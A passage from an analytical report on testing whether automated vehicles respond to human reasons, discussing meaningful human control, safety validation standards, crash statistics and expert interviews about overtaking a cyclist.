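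Explanations can widen the gap. If car C displayed the message "passing to give the cyclist more room", its passengers would probably approve of it even more, but they would be wrong about why it passed. Suryana and colleagues warn that unfaithful explanations can create false confidence in a driving system. Kozlovski sees the same danger in methods that build a second model to interpret the first, because their output may be only a plausible story about the decision.

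People can also easily make the opposite error and judge reasonable behavior to be unreasonable. Suppose a car waits behind the cyclist because its radar has picked up a motorcycle that the passenger cannot see. The passenger sees an empty lane and thinks the car is timid. An honest explanation would help here, and a tester who wants to measure acceptance properly should tell people about the motorcycle before asking them whether the car's behavior was acceptable.

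Reasonable driving seems to involve more than what people accept. When people learn about the motorcycle, they revise their verdicts and regard the new verdict as a correction, which is hard to explain if the first verdict had settled whether the driving was reasonable. Acceptance should still be tested separately, because people may refuse to ride in a car that behaves well, or keep switching it off. Also, if cyclists consistently object to a manoeuvre that the experts recommend, the experts may have left out one of the cyclists' reasons.

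### Actual and justified reasons

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes motivating reasons, the beliefs and desires on which a person acts, from normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because they wrongly believe it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Likewise, a passenger may want the car to hurry to a meeting without knowing that it has been cancelled. If the car overtakes to save time, it tracks the passenger's motivating reason but not a normative one.

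Researchers on meaningful human control have mostly treated people's actual reasons as the ones that matter. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of reasons consists of intentions, plans and values, which Veluwenkamp points out are not, strictly speaking, reasons. His argument for justified reasons draws on the theories of responsibility from which tracking comes. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, the craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it, but lacks control because they cannot act on the good reasons to stop. If responsibility depends on responding to good reasons, a theory of control based on responsibility should require machines to respond to them too. The scale could still be used, with justified reasons at each distance from the car's movement.

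Kozlovski objects with the case of a gambling addict who tells the car to drive to a casino, where they will lose their child's college fund. The trip is a terrible idea, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Kozlovski suggests using the moral operating domain to exclude the passenger's choice of destination from what the car evaluates. A defender of Veluwenkamp could also say that adults have a justified claim to decide where they go, and that the car should respond to that claim. Either answer seems workable for destinations. For manoeuvres, justified reasons seem the better standard, because a passenger's mistaken belief that the lane is clear doesn't justify pulling out.

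A tester can separate the facts from what people believe about them by varying each independently. For example, a passenger could say they are late in two runs but actually be late in only one. A car can hardly be faulted for acting on what its passenger says, so it makes sense to judge it on facts it could have detected and to record people's beliefs as a separate variable.

### Whose reasons

Veluwenkamp's second argument is that reasons may not belong to particular people. According to classical utilitarianism, the cyclist's discomfort is as much a reason for the passenger, the designer and the rule-maker as it is for the cyclist. If all reasons are shared in this way, we cannot work out who is responsible for a car from the reasons it tracks. Veluwenkamp considers three responses. One can deny that reasons are shared, which means rejecting a popular family of moral theories. One can return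 to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, but lose the support of the theories of responsibility. Or one can use tracking only to assess whether the car responds to the right reasons, and use tracing alone to determine who is responsible. He finds the last option the most plausible.

It is also the most convenient for testing, because a tester can measure how a car responds to the cyclist's discomfort without deciding whose reason it is. The tester still has to decide whose interests to include, as car C shows, and reasonable people may disagree about that. A test report should list the people and reasons the tester counted, so that a reader who would have included the driver behind can work out the result with that driver included.

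In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that some harms are nobody's fault and that designers, manufacturers or regulators can be blamed indirectly for the rest. They think people should worry instead about a "control gap", in which a machine's causal control falls short of the guidance control it should emulate, and the machine imposes more risk than is morally acceptable. If risk is the whole standard, an evaluation would need to measure little more than danger to other people. Car A might well pass such an evaluation, because following a cyclist at a safe distance endangers hardly anyone. But the complaint about car A is that it disregards people's reasons even when the stakes are small, and a test of risk would not detect that.

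### One meaning or several, all or nothing

Robbins (2023), in *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, complains that people use the term narrowly and intuitively, as if its meaning were obvious. He examines it word by word and finds open questions, such as which humans should have control and over what, but he does not try to settle on the real meaning. If he is right, two laboratories could both report that a car is under meaningful human control and mean quite different things.

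The concept may still be useful as a heading for more specific results. Anyone can check a statement such as "This car waits for oncoming vehicles up to six seconds away, whoever is behind it", whatever they think the heading means. But Robbins's criticism does rule out concluding from a few such results that the car is under human control, without saying which humans and which behaviour.

The verdict may also be a matter of degree. Fischer and Ravizza treat moral responsibility as a threshold that a person either meets or doesn't, and allow degrees only for blame. Coates and Swenson think responsibility itself comes in degrees, which they propose comparing by asking how different the situation would have to be before the person acted on a sufficient reason. For example, Marcia would leave her flat only for a fire or a million dollars. Thomas, who leaves a friend at the airport because a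 favourite film is on television, would presumably have got up for much less, which makes him more reactive and more to blame.

For a car, the equivalent would be the smallest change that alters its decision. One car might overtake after twenty seconds behind the cyclist and another only after five minutes. Unlike in Marcia's case, a smaller change is not always better, because a car that crosses double solid lines after two seconds changes its decision too readily. Evaluators would have to compare the point at which the car decides to pass with the point at which the reasons begin to favour passing, though the latter will often be a range rather than an exact point.

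Suryana proposes that meaningful human control is a principle to guide design, not an end-state, which fits the prediction that nobody will ever declare a system fully under such control. Both are propositions for debate at a doctoral defence rather than findings, but the need for selectivity supports them, since there is always another irrelevant feature to test. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues similarly say that whether a system stays within its moral operating domain is "not a binary check".

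Regulators, however, must either allow a car on the road or not. They can make that decision even though responsiveness to reasons is a matter of degree. A laboratory can certify that a thermometer is accurate to within half a degree between 0 and 100 °C without declaring it perfect. A certificate for a car could take the same form. It would have to state the range of gaps, speeds and weather the testers tried, whose reasons they counted, and how often the car failed.

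## How standard safety validation works and what it leaves untested

Regulators and engineers already have a process called safety validation, which is meant to show that an automated vehicle's risk of causing harm is acceptably low. Engineers look for hazards, test the vehicle in dangerous scenarios and set out the evidence in a written argument. Once the vehicle is on the road, they count its crashes.

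### Hazards and the safety case

The search for hazards starts with electrical and electronic faults, which the car industry's standard ISO 26262 covers. Under the standard, engineers list what could go wrong, such as the brakes coming on by themselves on a motorway. They rate each event by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it would matter, and how easily the people involved could keep control. Events with worse ratings lead to stricter design requirements.

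Automated cars can also be dangerous when nothing is broken. A camera may work as its makers specified and still miss a cyclist against a low sun. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of danger under the name "safety of the intended functionality", along with foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. Developers address known hazardous situations by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive. They also have to search for ones nobody has thought of yet. Since they can't prove that they have found them all, they have to argue that the remaining risk is small enough.

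In the cyclist scene, a hazard analysis would include running into the cyclist, clipping them during a pass and colliding head-on with an oncoming vehicle. It would probably leave out staying behind the cyclist for ten minutes, because that injures nobody. An imaginative analyst might still add it because a driver stuck behind the automated car could lose patience and overtake both of them on a bend. Even then, the analysis would count only the possible crash, not the cyclist's discomfort or the passenger's lost time.

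The results go into a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what the argument should cover. The developer breaks a general claim, such as "this car can drive in Phoenix without a driver", into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. UL 4600 contains no driving test or pass mark, so developers choose their own criteria and have to defend them to an independent assessor. They also have to define indicators that would reveal after launch that a claim was false. For example, if a claim is that the car leaves cyclists 1.5 metres of space, and road data show that it often leaves only one metre, the claim is false even if the car has hit nobody.

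A developer could use the same format for a claim like "the car does not sit close behind a cyclist for more than a minute when it could safely pass", but has little incentive to do so because the claim at the top of the argument is about harm.

### Testing in scenarios

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from staged or simulated scenarios, since dangerous situations are too rare for developers to wait for them on the road. ISO 34502, also from 2022, provides a framework for choosing these scenarios. It groups sources of danger by the part of driving they disturb: glare disturbs perception, a car cutting in disturbs the traffic around the vehicle, and ice disturbs control of the vehicle. Testers take a general type of scenario, set ranges for the speeds and distances, and run many specific versions. The vehicle has to avoid only those collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and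 that a careful and competent driver could have prevented.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. Autoware.Universe is an open-source system designed to drive without supervision under set conditions. It showed only 6 of the 14 behavioural competencies tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The tests also found previously unknown unsafe scenarios, which is the purpose of the search under ISO 21448.

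These tests partly overlap with tests of reasons. A safety tester who moves an oncoming car closer in small steps, to find the distance at which the automated vehicle starts to crash, is also testing covariation. But the safety tester doesn't need to vary the passenger's appointment or how long a car has been following the cyclist.

### Counting crashes on the road

The newest comparison of driverless cars with human drivers comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those that police recorded for human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It adjusts the human rates to give more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate, assuming that people do not report 32% of injury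 crashes to police.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, provide a check from outside Waymo. They used a smaller set of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Driverless car companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

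| Comparison | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, about 50 million miles | Serious enough to report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

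Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. Teoh and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75% for their reduction. Waymo's injury rate corresponds to about 182 crashes, and a standard calculation from that count gives a reduction of roughly 79% to 85%. That range doesn't include uncertainty about the human benchmark. Even without any correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%.

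There is less evidence on cyclists. Teoh and colleagues found three reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one (confidence interval 0.38 to 3.69), so Waymo's cars could be much better or much worse than people around cyclists. The company's newer figures are more informative. They show 9 crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with 65 expected at the human rate. Head-on collisions also matter to the cyclist scene, because double solid lines are there to prevent them. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, a difference that could easily be chance.

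Neither source treats a low crash rate as proof that a car is safe. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, as Teoh and colleagues point out, so a car can beat the average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says it relies on its safety case to decide whether a software version is safe enough to release, and that it has not yet driven enough miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes. The results also don't transfer to other companies, most of which publish little or nothing about their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage data because it compares the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have. This method covers every company that reports crashes, but it cannot measure how often the crashes happen.

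Measuring crash rates also doesn't directly test any of the five claims about reasons, and a fleet of taxis that drove like car A might have a very low crash rate.

### The careful and competent driver

Several laws avoid the problem with the human average by comparing the vehicle with a good driver. British law already defines dangerous driving as driving far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar standard for automated vehicles. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, with the aim that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that their use will make the roads safer overall. The government opened a call for evidence on the principles in June 2025, and at that time planned to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027.

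UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, specifies how quickly this driver brakes, which the Act does not. Its guidance includes a simple model of a driver facing a car that cuts in. Once the other car has visibly begun to leave its lane, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to a maximum of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

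Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a car travelling at 20 metres per second starts to cut in. The model driver takes 1.15 seconds to begin braking, and the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres in that time. It shrinks by another 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, which leaves a speed difference of 7.7 metres per second. Full braking removes that difference while the gap shrinks by a further 3.9 metres. The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid a collision.

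If the other car starts to cut in 25 metres ahead, the model driver avoids it with four metres to spare, so the automated car has to avoid it too. If it cuts in 15 metres ahead, the model driver crashes, and the guidance treats the collision as one a careful person could not have prevented. Such a model is attractive because two laboratories with the same data will get the same answer.

The model driver, however, does nothing until the other car is already moving across, whereas a careful human may notice an indicator, or see that the other car is catching up with a slow lorry, and ease off early. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) compared the regulation's models with what human drivers did when other cars cut in, and concluded that the models were not good representations of careful and competent drivers.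 If the model reacts later than a careful person would, regulators may excuse crashes that a careful person would have avoided, and if it performs better than any person could, they may reject a car that would have made the roads safer.

Regulation 157 covers only roads that are closed to cyclists and pedestrians and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, so even a perfect model of a cut-in would not help with the cyclist scene.

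The newer UN rules have a much wider scope. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel texts on automated driving systems, because its members belong to two different treaties. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which takes effect in a country only when that country puts it into its own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a collection of official session reports, records that China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that voted for it on 24 June.

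The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the treaty's members a formal notice on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had given the waiting time as roughly one month, which conflicts with the formal notice.

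Under both texts, a vehicle must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show this with a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and road tests. They must also monitor the vehicles after they go on sale. A government authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules depend more on this kind of evidence than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

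The rules don't include a single definition of the competent and careful driver. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), under which each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the concept. A manufacturer could use a reference driver, as Regulation 157 does, or describe the behaviour expected of a competent and careful driver. Under a related amendment on GlobalAutoRegs, no single approach is presumed to be better. By September, governments were discussing a revised version of the guidance.

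This flexibility could let manufacturers take human reasons into account. A manufacturer describing how a competent and careful driver behaves might include not hounding cyclists, since few people would call a driver who did that careful. But the standard concerns the level of safety, so an assessor would have little ground for rejecting a manufacturer that left this out.

### The duty of a reasonable driver

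Philip Koopman, an engineer who helped write UL 4600, and the law professor William Widen think the vehicle should also be compared with a good driver after each crash. In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), they argue that totals for a whole fleet are useful for judging safety over the long term but are a weak basis for deciding whether to put a vehicle on the road now. A fleet could reduce total deaths while moving some of the risk onto pedestrians, and the crashes it avoids elsewhere do little for the people it hits.

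One proposal treats the computer as a driver with a duty of care. When an automated vehicle causes a loss, a court would compare its behaviour with what an attentive, unimpaired and reasonable human driver would have done in the same situation. The manufacturer would be liable for how the vehicle drove if it did worse than that driver, however good the fleet's statistics were, but not if it did as well. The court would not need to identify the faulty line of code, just as it doesn't need to examine a human driver's brain to find that driver negligent.

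Judging an automated vehicle against a reasonable driver is closer to a test of reasons than anything in the engineering standards. A reasonable driver considers the whole situation, and a court can accept that a driver was right to cross a solid line to avoid a child. This approach also requires little theory, because judges and juries have been deciding what reasonable drivers do for about as long as there have been cars.

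A court applies the reasonable-driver standard only after somebody has suffered a loss. The Tesla that stays behind the cyclist causes no injury or damage, so no court would examine its behaviour. Courts also examine one event at a time, so if a car brakes for a pedestrian but would have hit the same pedestrian in a darker coat, there is no case until such a collision happens. Testers could apply the standard without waiting for a crash by showing recorded manoeuvres to a panel and asking what a reasonable driver would have done. The panel's answer would serve as a reference decision, much like the experts' recommendation in *CARE-Drive*.

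### Two manoeuvres that pass the same test

The cyclist scene shows that a collision test may reveal little about which manoeuvre is reasonable. Suppose the cyclist is riding at 4 metres per second (about 9 mph) and the car is 10 metres behind at the same speed. A common measure of danger is the time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present course and speed. Here the car is not gaining on the cyclist, so they would never collide. The car also has 2.5 seconds to react before it reaches the cyclist's current position. Both readings would be just as good after ten minutes of following like this.

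Now suppose that the car overtakes. It moves fully into the other lane before it speeds up to 10 metres per second, and leaves the cyclist two metres of space. To get from 10 metres behind the cyclist to 13 metres in front, it has to gain about 30 metres, including the lengths of the bicycle and the car. At a speed difference of 6 metres per second, that takes five seconds, during which the car covers 50 metres. (This ignores the time it takes to speed up.)

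The danger is an oncoming vehicle that appears just as the car begins to pass. At 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h, it covers 70 metres in the five seconds the pass takes. If the car could see 240 metres of empty road when it started, the two are still 120 metres apart when the pass is complete. They are closing at 24 metres per second, so the time to collision is five seconds, and the car is ready to move back into its own lane.

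A tester who requires no contact and a time to collision of at least three seconds would pass both manoeuvres. This test is still useful, because it would fail the same overtake with only 150 metres of clear road, but it gives no basis for choosing between the two manoeuvres that pass. If the tester added a check for traffic violations, the overtake would fail and following would pass, but only because the check gives the lines absolute priority over everything else.

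Suryana and colleagues make the same complaint about the measures researchers use for driving software. These include collision rates, scores for obeying the rules, and how far a planned trajectory (the vehicle's position and speed at each moment) departs from a recorded one. Several safe trajectories may be available that differ in how well they fit what people want, and these measures were not designed to detect that difference. Other methods score each trajectory against the reasons of the people involved, or change one reason at a time.

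| | Safety validation | Tests of reason-responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the risk of harm acceptably low? | Does the vehicle respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people? |
| Unit of analysis | A hazard, a test scenario or a fleet's total mileage | A decision, compared across versions of a scene that differ in one reason |
| Scenarios | Foreseeable dangers, such as a car cutting in | Everyday conflicts in which more than one manoeuvre may be safe |
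| Metric | Collisions, time to collision, injury crashes per million miles | Agreement with a reference decision; change in the decision when a reason changes |
| Pass criterion | No unreasonable risk; at least as safe as a careful and competent driver | No agreed threshold |
| Source of authority | Legislation, regulators and standards bodies | Experts, road users and philosophical theory, without legal force |

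The last two rows pose the most difficulty for tests of reasons. A company that fails a safety review may not be allowed to put its car on the road, but no law requires a test of whether the car responds to the cyclist's discomfort, and nobody has set a threshold for passing one.

### How much the law already covers

A safety engineer could reasonably reply that validation already takes human reasons into account. ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral concepts, so validation begins with a moral judgment. Traffic law records how legislators settled earlier conflicts between road users. On this view, a company that obeys the law and writes an honest safety case is responding to people's reasons through institutions with a better claim to weigh them than a panel of experts in a laboratory.

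The cyclist scene provides some support for this. In Britain, the Highway Code allows a driver to cross a solid white centre line to pass a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less if the road is clear, so the overtake worked out above would be legal there. Ohio also lets drivers cross its no-passing lines to overtake a vehicle moving at less than half the speed limit, if they can see far enough ahead and do not need to speed. Legislators in both places seem to have noticed the same problem as the researchers in Delft, and they solved it by writing exceptions into the rules, without using a theory of meaningful human control.

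Law-makers also keep reconsidering whose interests count. During negotiations on the new UN rules, the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. According to the session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the negotiators agreed to consider the proposal further. They noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists.

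The more serious worry is that a softer test could excuse rule-breaking. In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their software could let them roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph when it detected no relevant traffic or people nearby. Many human drivers also do this, and it saves time and energy when there is apparently nobody to endanger. But the car relies on its sensors to judge whether anyone is there, and its software could repeat a misjudgement in thousands of cars, which a single human driver cannot do. If a company could defend each violation by listing the reasons for it, regulators would have to argue about every case, usually with less information than the company has.

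Based on Waymo's figures, its vehicles had about 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If testing whether vehicles respond to human reasons delayed a system with such a record, or made it drive less cautiously, the harm could easily outweigh the benefit to cyclists of no longer having a car behind them.

These are good arguments for keeping safety validation and running it first, but weaker arguments against testing anything else. The law leaves most everyday driving choices open. British law, for example, permits the overtake but doesn't require it. The Automated Vehicles Act also allows for some traffic infractions, since a vehicle counts as driving legally if its risk of committing one is "acceptably low". Someone will have to decide which infractions are acceptable, and reasons seem relevant to that decision.

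One compromise is to test for reasons only among manoeuvres that have already passed the safety and legal checks. That would rule out Tesla's rolling stops and work well for the cyclist in Britain. On the American road in the video, however, it would exclude the overtake before anyone had considered it, and the car would stay where it is. Legislators could fix this by adopting a rule like Ohio's, but they would have to foresee each exception, including other obstacles in the lane such as a fallen branch or a parked delivery van.

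## Finding the relevant reasons and the scenarios in which they conflict

Safety engineers can draw test scenes from crash records and lists of known dangers, but a tester who wants to know whether a car responds to human reasons must first find out what reasons people have and in which everyday situations those reasons favour different manoeuvres. Suryana and colleagues at Delft began by interviewing 18 specialists. They released the results as a preprint in July 2025 and published them in a journal that December.

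### Eighteen interviews

The researchers wrote to 35 people, found through their professional networks and later through referrals, and about half agreed to take part. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry. Their fields included motion planning, ethics, human factors and traffic psychology, and one specialised in law. According to the list of participants, seven worked in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. The researchers describe the group as coming from seven countries, but that is the number of countries they wrote to.

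Each interview lasted up to an hour and followed a list of 21 questions. The experts first said what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and which moral aspects mattered. They then watched an edited clip of the cyclist scene and predicted what everyone in it would do, and why. Next, they ranked the passenger, the cyclist and the road policymaker by importance. Finally, they ranked three possible manoeuvres and scored how well each person was considered in a fourth.

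To list the reasons in the open answers, the researchers split the transcripts into single statements and separated what the car should do from why it should do it. For example, "slow down near pedestrians" is a behaviour, and the safety of vulnerable people is the reason for it. They noted whose reason each one was and assigned it to one or more of the four levels, from moral to operational. When an expert gave no reason, the researchers sometimes inferred one from the context.

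Members of the team assigned the levels independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was respectable on the moral level (0.77 for one pair of coders) and the tactical level (0.62 for another pair), but low on the strategic level (0.11 to 0.22) and the operational level (0.00 to 0.18).

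A low kappa is less worrying when a label is rare. If two coders each apply a label to 5 statements out of 100, and never to the same one, they still agree on 90 statements, yet kappa is slightly below zero. Operational reasons rarely came up in these interviews, which may partly explain the low kappa. Even so, a tester should not rely heavily on whether a reason counts as strategic or operational. The coders settled their disagreements by discussion and then worked out 13 narrower categories together, so there is no independent check on the categories.

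The last column below counts the experts whom the researchers cite for each category in their summary of the interviews.

| Category | What the car should respond to | Experts cited |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction management | Other people's intentions, and their need to understand the car's | 9 |
| Safety | The risk of harm, for example where the car cannot see far | 8 |
| Rule compliance | Traffic law, and what others expect because of it | 6 |
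| Fairness | Everyone's claim to equal protection, whatever their wealth or identity | 6 |
| Social appropriateness | What people nearby find polite or threatening | 5 |
| Comfort | The occupants' dislike of harsh braking and needless yielding | 4 |
| Efficiency | The wish to arrive sooner and to keep traffic moving | 3 |
| Cultural adaptation | Local customs, such as who gives way to whom | 2 |
| Environmental impact | Emissions and wasted fuel | 1 |
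| Acceptance | Whether people will trust and use such cars over time | 1 |
| Vigilance and readiness | The limited attention of a supervising driver | 1 |
| Control transition | The driver's need for a clear warning before taking over | 1 |
| Continuous control | The need to monitor the surroundings constantly | 1 |

Five of the 13 categories come from one expert each. The last four interviews added no new category, which Suryana and colleagues take as a sign that the main themes had stabilised. That is probably true for experts like these, whom the researchers chose for their knowledge of automated vehicles, but cyclists, bus drivers or police officers might well have added something. The researchers say that the list is not exhaustive and reflects mainly Western views.

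Some items on the list are more useful for a test than others. Vigilance and control transition do not apply to a driverless vehicle, because it has no supervising driver. People presumably accept a car partly because it responds well to their other reasons, so a tester who counts acceptance as a further reason risks counting the cyclist's comfort twice.

### What the experts ranked and what they recommended

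Seventeen experts ranked the three people. One refused, arguing that legal and safety obligations should settle the matter, not preferences between people.

| Person | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Road policymaker | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The question made this result likely. The experts read that the cyclist wanted a safe distance, the policymaker wanted everyone to stay in their lanes for safety, and the passenger wanted to get to the office on time. Few people will put punctuality above somebody's safety. The ranking also doesn't determine which manoeuvre the car should make, because a car can give the cyclist a safe distance by staying well back or by passing with a wide gap. Two of the experts who wanted the car to overtake seem, by elimination, to have ranked the policymaker first.

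The question about manoeuvres had a worse problem. The questionnaire that Suryana and colleagues printed with the preprint included descriptions of whose interests each manoeuvre served and whose it neglected. According to these descriptions, staying behind "doesn't consider the AV passenger's desire to get to the office on time", passing within the lane ignores the cyclist's safety, and passing in the opposite lane ignores the road rules. An expert who thought that following the cyclist also neglected the cyclist's interests, because of the car close behind, would have read that it did not. The published analysis covers the ranking of people but not the ranking of manoeuvres, so there are no counts for the manoeuvres.

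The description of the fourth manoeuvre also seems to contain a copying error. The car overtakes by crossing partly into the opposite lane, but it is described as keeping to its lane and neglecting the passenger's wish to be on time. Readers who use the scores for that manoeuvre should keep this in mind.

None of this wording could have influenced the experts' earlier answers about the clip, which are the ones later studies use. Those answers have a different problem, because the researchers asked what would happen and deliberately did not ask what should. Seven experts offered a recommendation anyway. Six wanted the car to overtake, and one, the specialist in law, wanted it to follow. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana and colleagues call these six a "clear majority" of experts. They are a majority of those who gave a recommendation but only a third of the 18 experts, and people who volunteer a view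 may hold it more strongly than the rest.

The predictions cannot be counted as additional data. Five experts predicted an overtake because they expected the person in the car to lose patience and take the wheel. That is a prediction about commuters and provides little evidence of how software ought to drive. Another expert predicted an overtake because it would be legal in Britain.

The experts may not have pictured the same scene. In the description, no safe passing zone was visible but the opposite lane was empty. One expert might have pictured a blind bend and another half a mile of open road, in which case they were judging different manoeuvres. The cyclist was travelling at half the car's speed, so each minute behind the bicycle would delay the passenger by half a minute, but the experts weren't told how long the car would have to follow.

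### Asking the public

Experts on automated driving have no special authority over how much a cyclist's discomfort matters, so it makes sense to ask other people too. Most of the well-known attempts to do this concern crashes. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people around the world chose whom a car should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone, and their answers differed greatly between cultures. Suryana and colleagues also cite a survey by Peng Liu and Jinting Liu in which participants favoured cars that protect their occupants at all costs. In the interviews, by contrast, nobody put the passenger first. The two results don't contradict each other, because the survey concerned risks to life and the interviews only a passenger's meeting, but they show that surveys about crashes reveal little about ordinary driving.

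Chloe Gros and colleagues propose a more general method called augmented utilitarianism. They describe each outcome by attributes such as harm, fairness and legality, consult people about how these should count, and combine them in a function that a car could use to compare its options. The method is meant for everyday decisions as well as emergencies, but Suryana and colleagues object that its worked examples still involve rare events, such as brake failure.

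Discrete-choice surveys would suit the cyclist scene well. Respondents choose between pairs of options that differ in several respects, such as the delay, the room left for the cyclist and whether the car crosses a solid line. A statistician then uses many such choices to estimate how much weight each feature carries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each minute saved adds 0.2 to the appeal of overtaking, relieving the cyclist adds 0.5, and crossing the line subtracts 0.8. An overtake that saves two minutes then scores 0.1 more than following. The standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)), predicts that about 52% of people would choose it. If overtaking saved no time, the score would be −0.3 and the share about 43%.

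Unlike a ranking, this gives exchange rates between reasons. In this example, crossing the line is as bad as a four-minute delay. A tester could use those rates to identify the versions of a scene on which the public has a firm view and those on which it is split. But people who think some reasons have no common unit will distrust the rates, and an average can also hide a conflict. If nine respondents in ten drive and one cycles, the weights will mostly reflect the drivers' views. It would be better to survey cyclists separately and publish both sets of weights.

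Survey answers also depend on what respondents imagine. The Delft questionnaire asked experts to picture themselves as the cyclist, which is a poor substitute for cycling. Experiments with cyclists suggest that being followed for about 20 seconds makes them feel less safe, which supports the experts who wanted the car to pass. They also suggest that cyclists are, and feel, at greater risk when an automated car overtakes them than when a human driver does. An expert who assumes that being passed is a relief for the cyclist may be imagining a human driver.

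### Is the illegal overtake the right answer?

The six experts who wanted the car to break the law by crossing the lines had reasons besides speed. Three mentioned the stress of having a car close behind the bicycle. Others thought a slow queue creates its own risks by disrupting traffic and frustrating people. One expert who made no formal recommendation thought human drivers would find it "stupid" to wait beside an empty lane.

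The legal specialist, by contrast, argued that a car that follows traffic law does not have to resolve unclear conflicts, since the law is a widely accepted basis for deciding. Another expert called the rules a stable reference when moral guidance is insufficient. Two saw policymakers as the legitimate representatives of everyone on the road, including those not in the scene. Even the expert most willing to bend rules to keep traffic steady did not want cars to copy unsafe local habits.

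Suryana and colleagues favor limited rule-breaking, but they changed the limits between versions. In the preprint, a car may break the law for comfort, efficiency or the environment as long as safety is "fully maintained". In the journal article, breaking the law must also serve the public good and not only the occupants' convenience, so the passenger's meeting alone can't justify crossing the lines.

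"Fully maintained" is a hard condition to meet. Moving into the opposite lane always adds some risk of a head-on collision, so read strictly, the condition would forbid every overtake. A looser reading would require comparing that risk with the risk of staying in lane, including the chance that an impatient driver further back tries to pass both vehicles. That comparison seems right, but nobody has made it for this road.

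The case for crossing also depends on how few options the experts had. Their main concern for the cyclist was a car following closely. *CARE-Drive* places the car 10 metres back at 13 km/h. Dropping back to 40 metres would give the cyclist much more room, with a one-time delay of about eight seconds for the passenger. The remaining reasons to cross would be the passenger's continuing delay and any queue behind the car, which are weaker grounds for breaking a safety rule.

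So the illegal overtake is a poor choice for the single right answer in a test. A vote of six to one doesn't settle the question, because the description was ambiguous, a good alternative was missing, and lawyers and traffic experts have serious reasons to disagree. Measuring agreement on a road where the overtake is legal, as it would be in Britain, would be safer. The American version is still worth running, but the tester should report what the car did without marking it right or wrong.

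### Building a scene

A useful scene needs at least two options that are safe enough to take seriously. In *CARE-Drive*, passing the cyclist within the lane is not safe enough, because the lane is 3 metres wide and the car 1.8 metres, which leaves 1.2 metres for both the bicycle and the gap. Suryana and colleagues include more options in their study of trajectories, where the car can follow or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. Dropping back, or waiting for a better place to pass, would be good additions.

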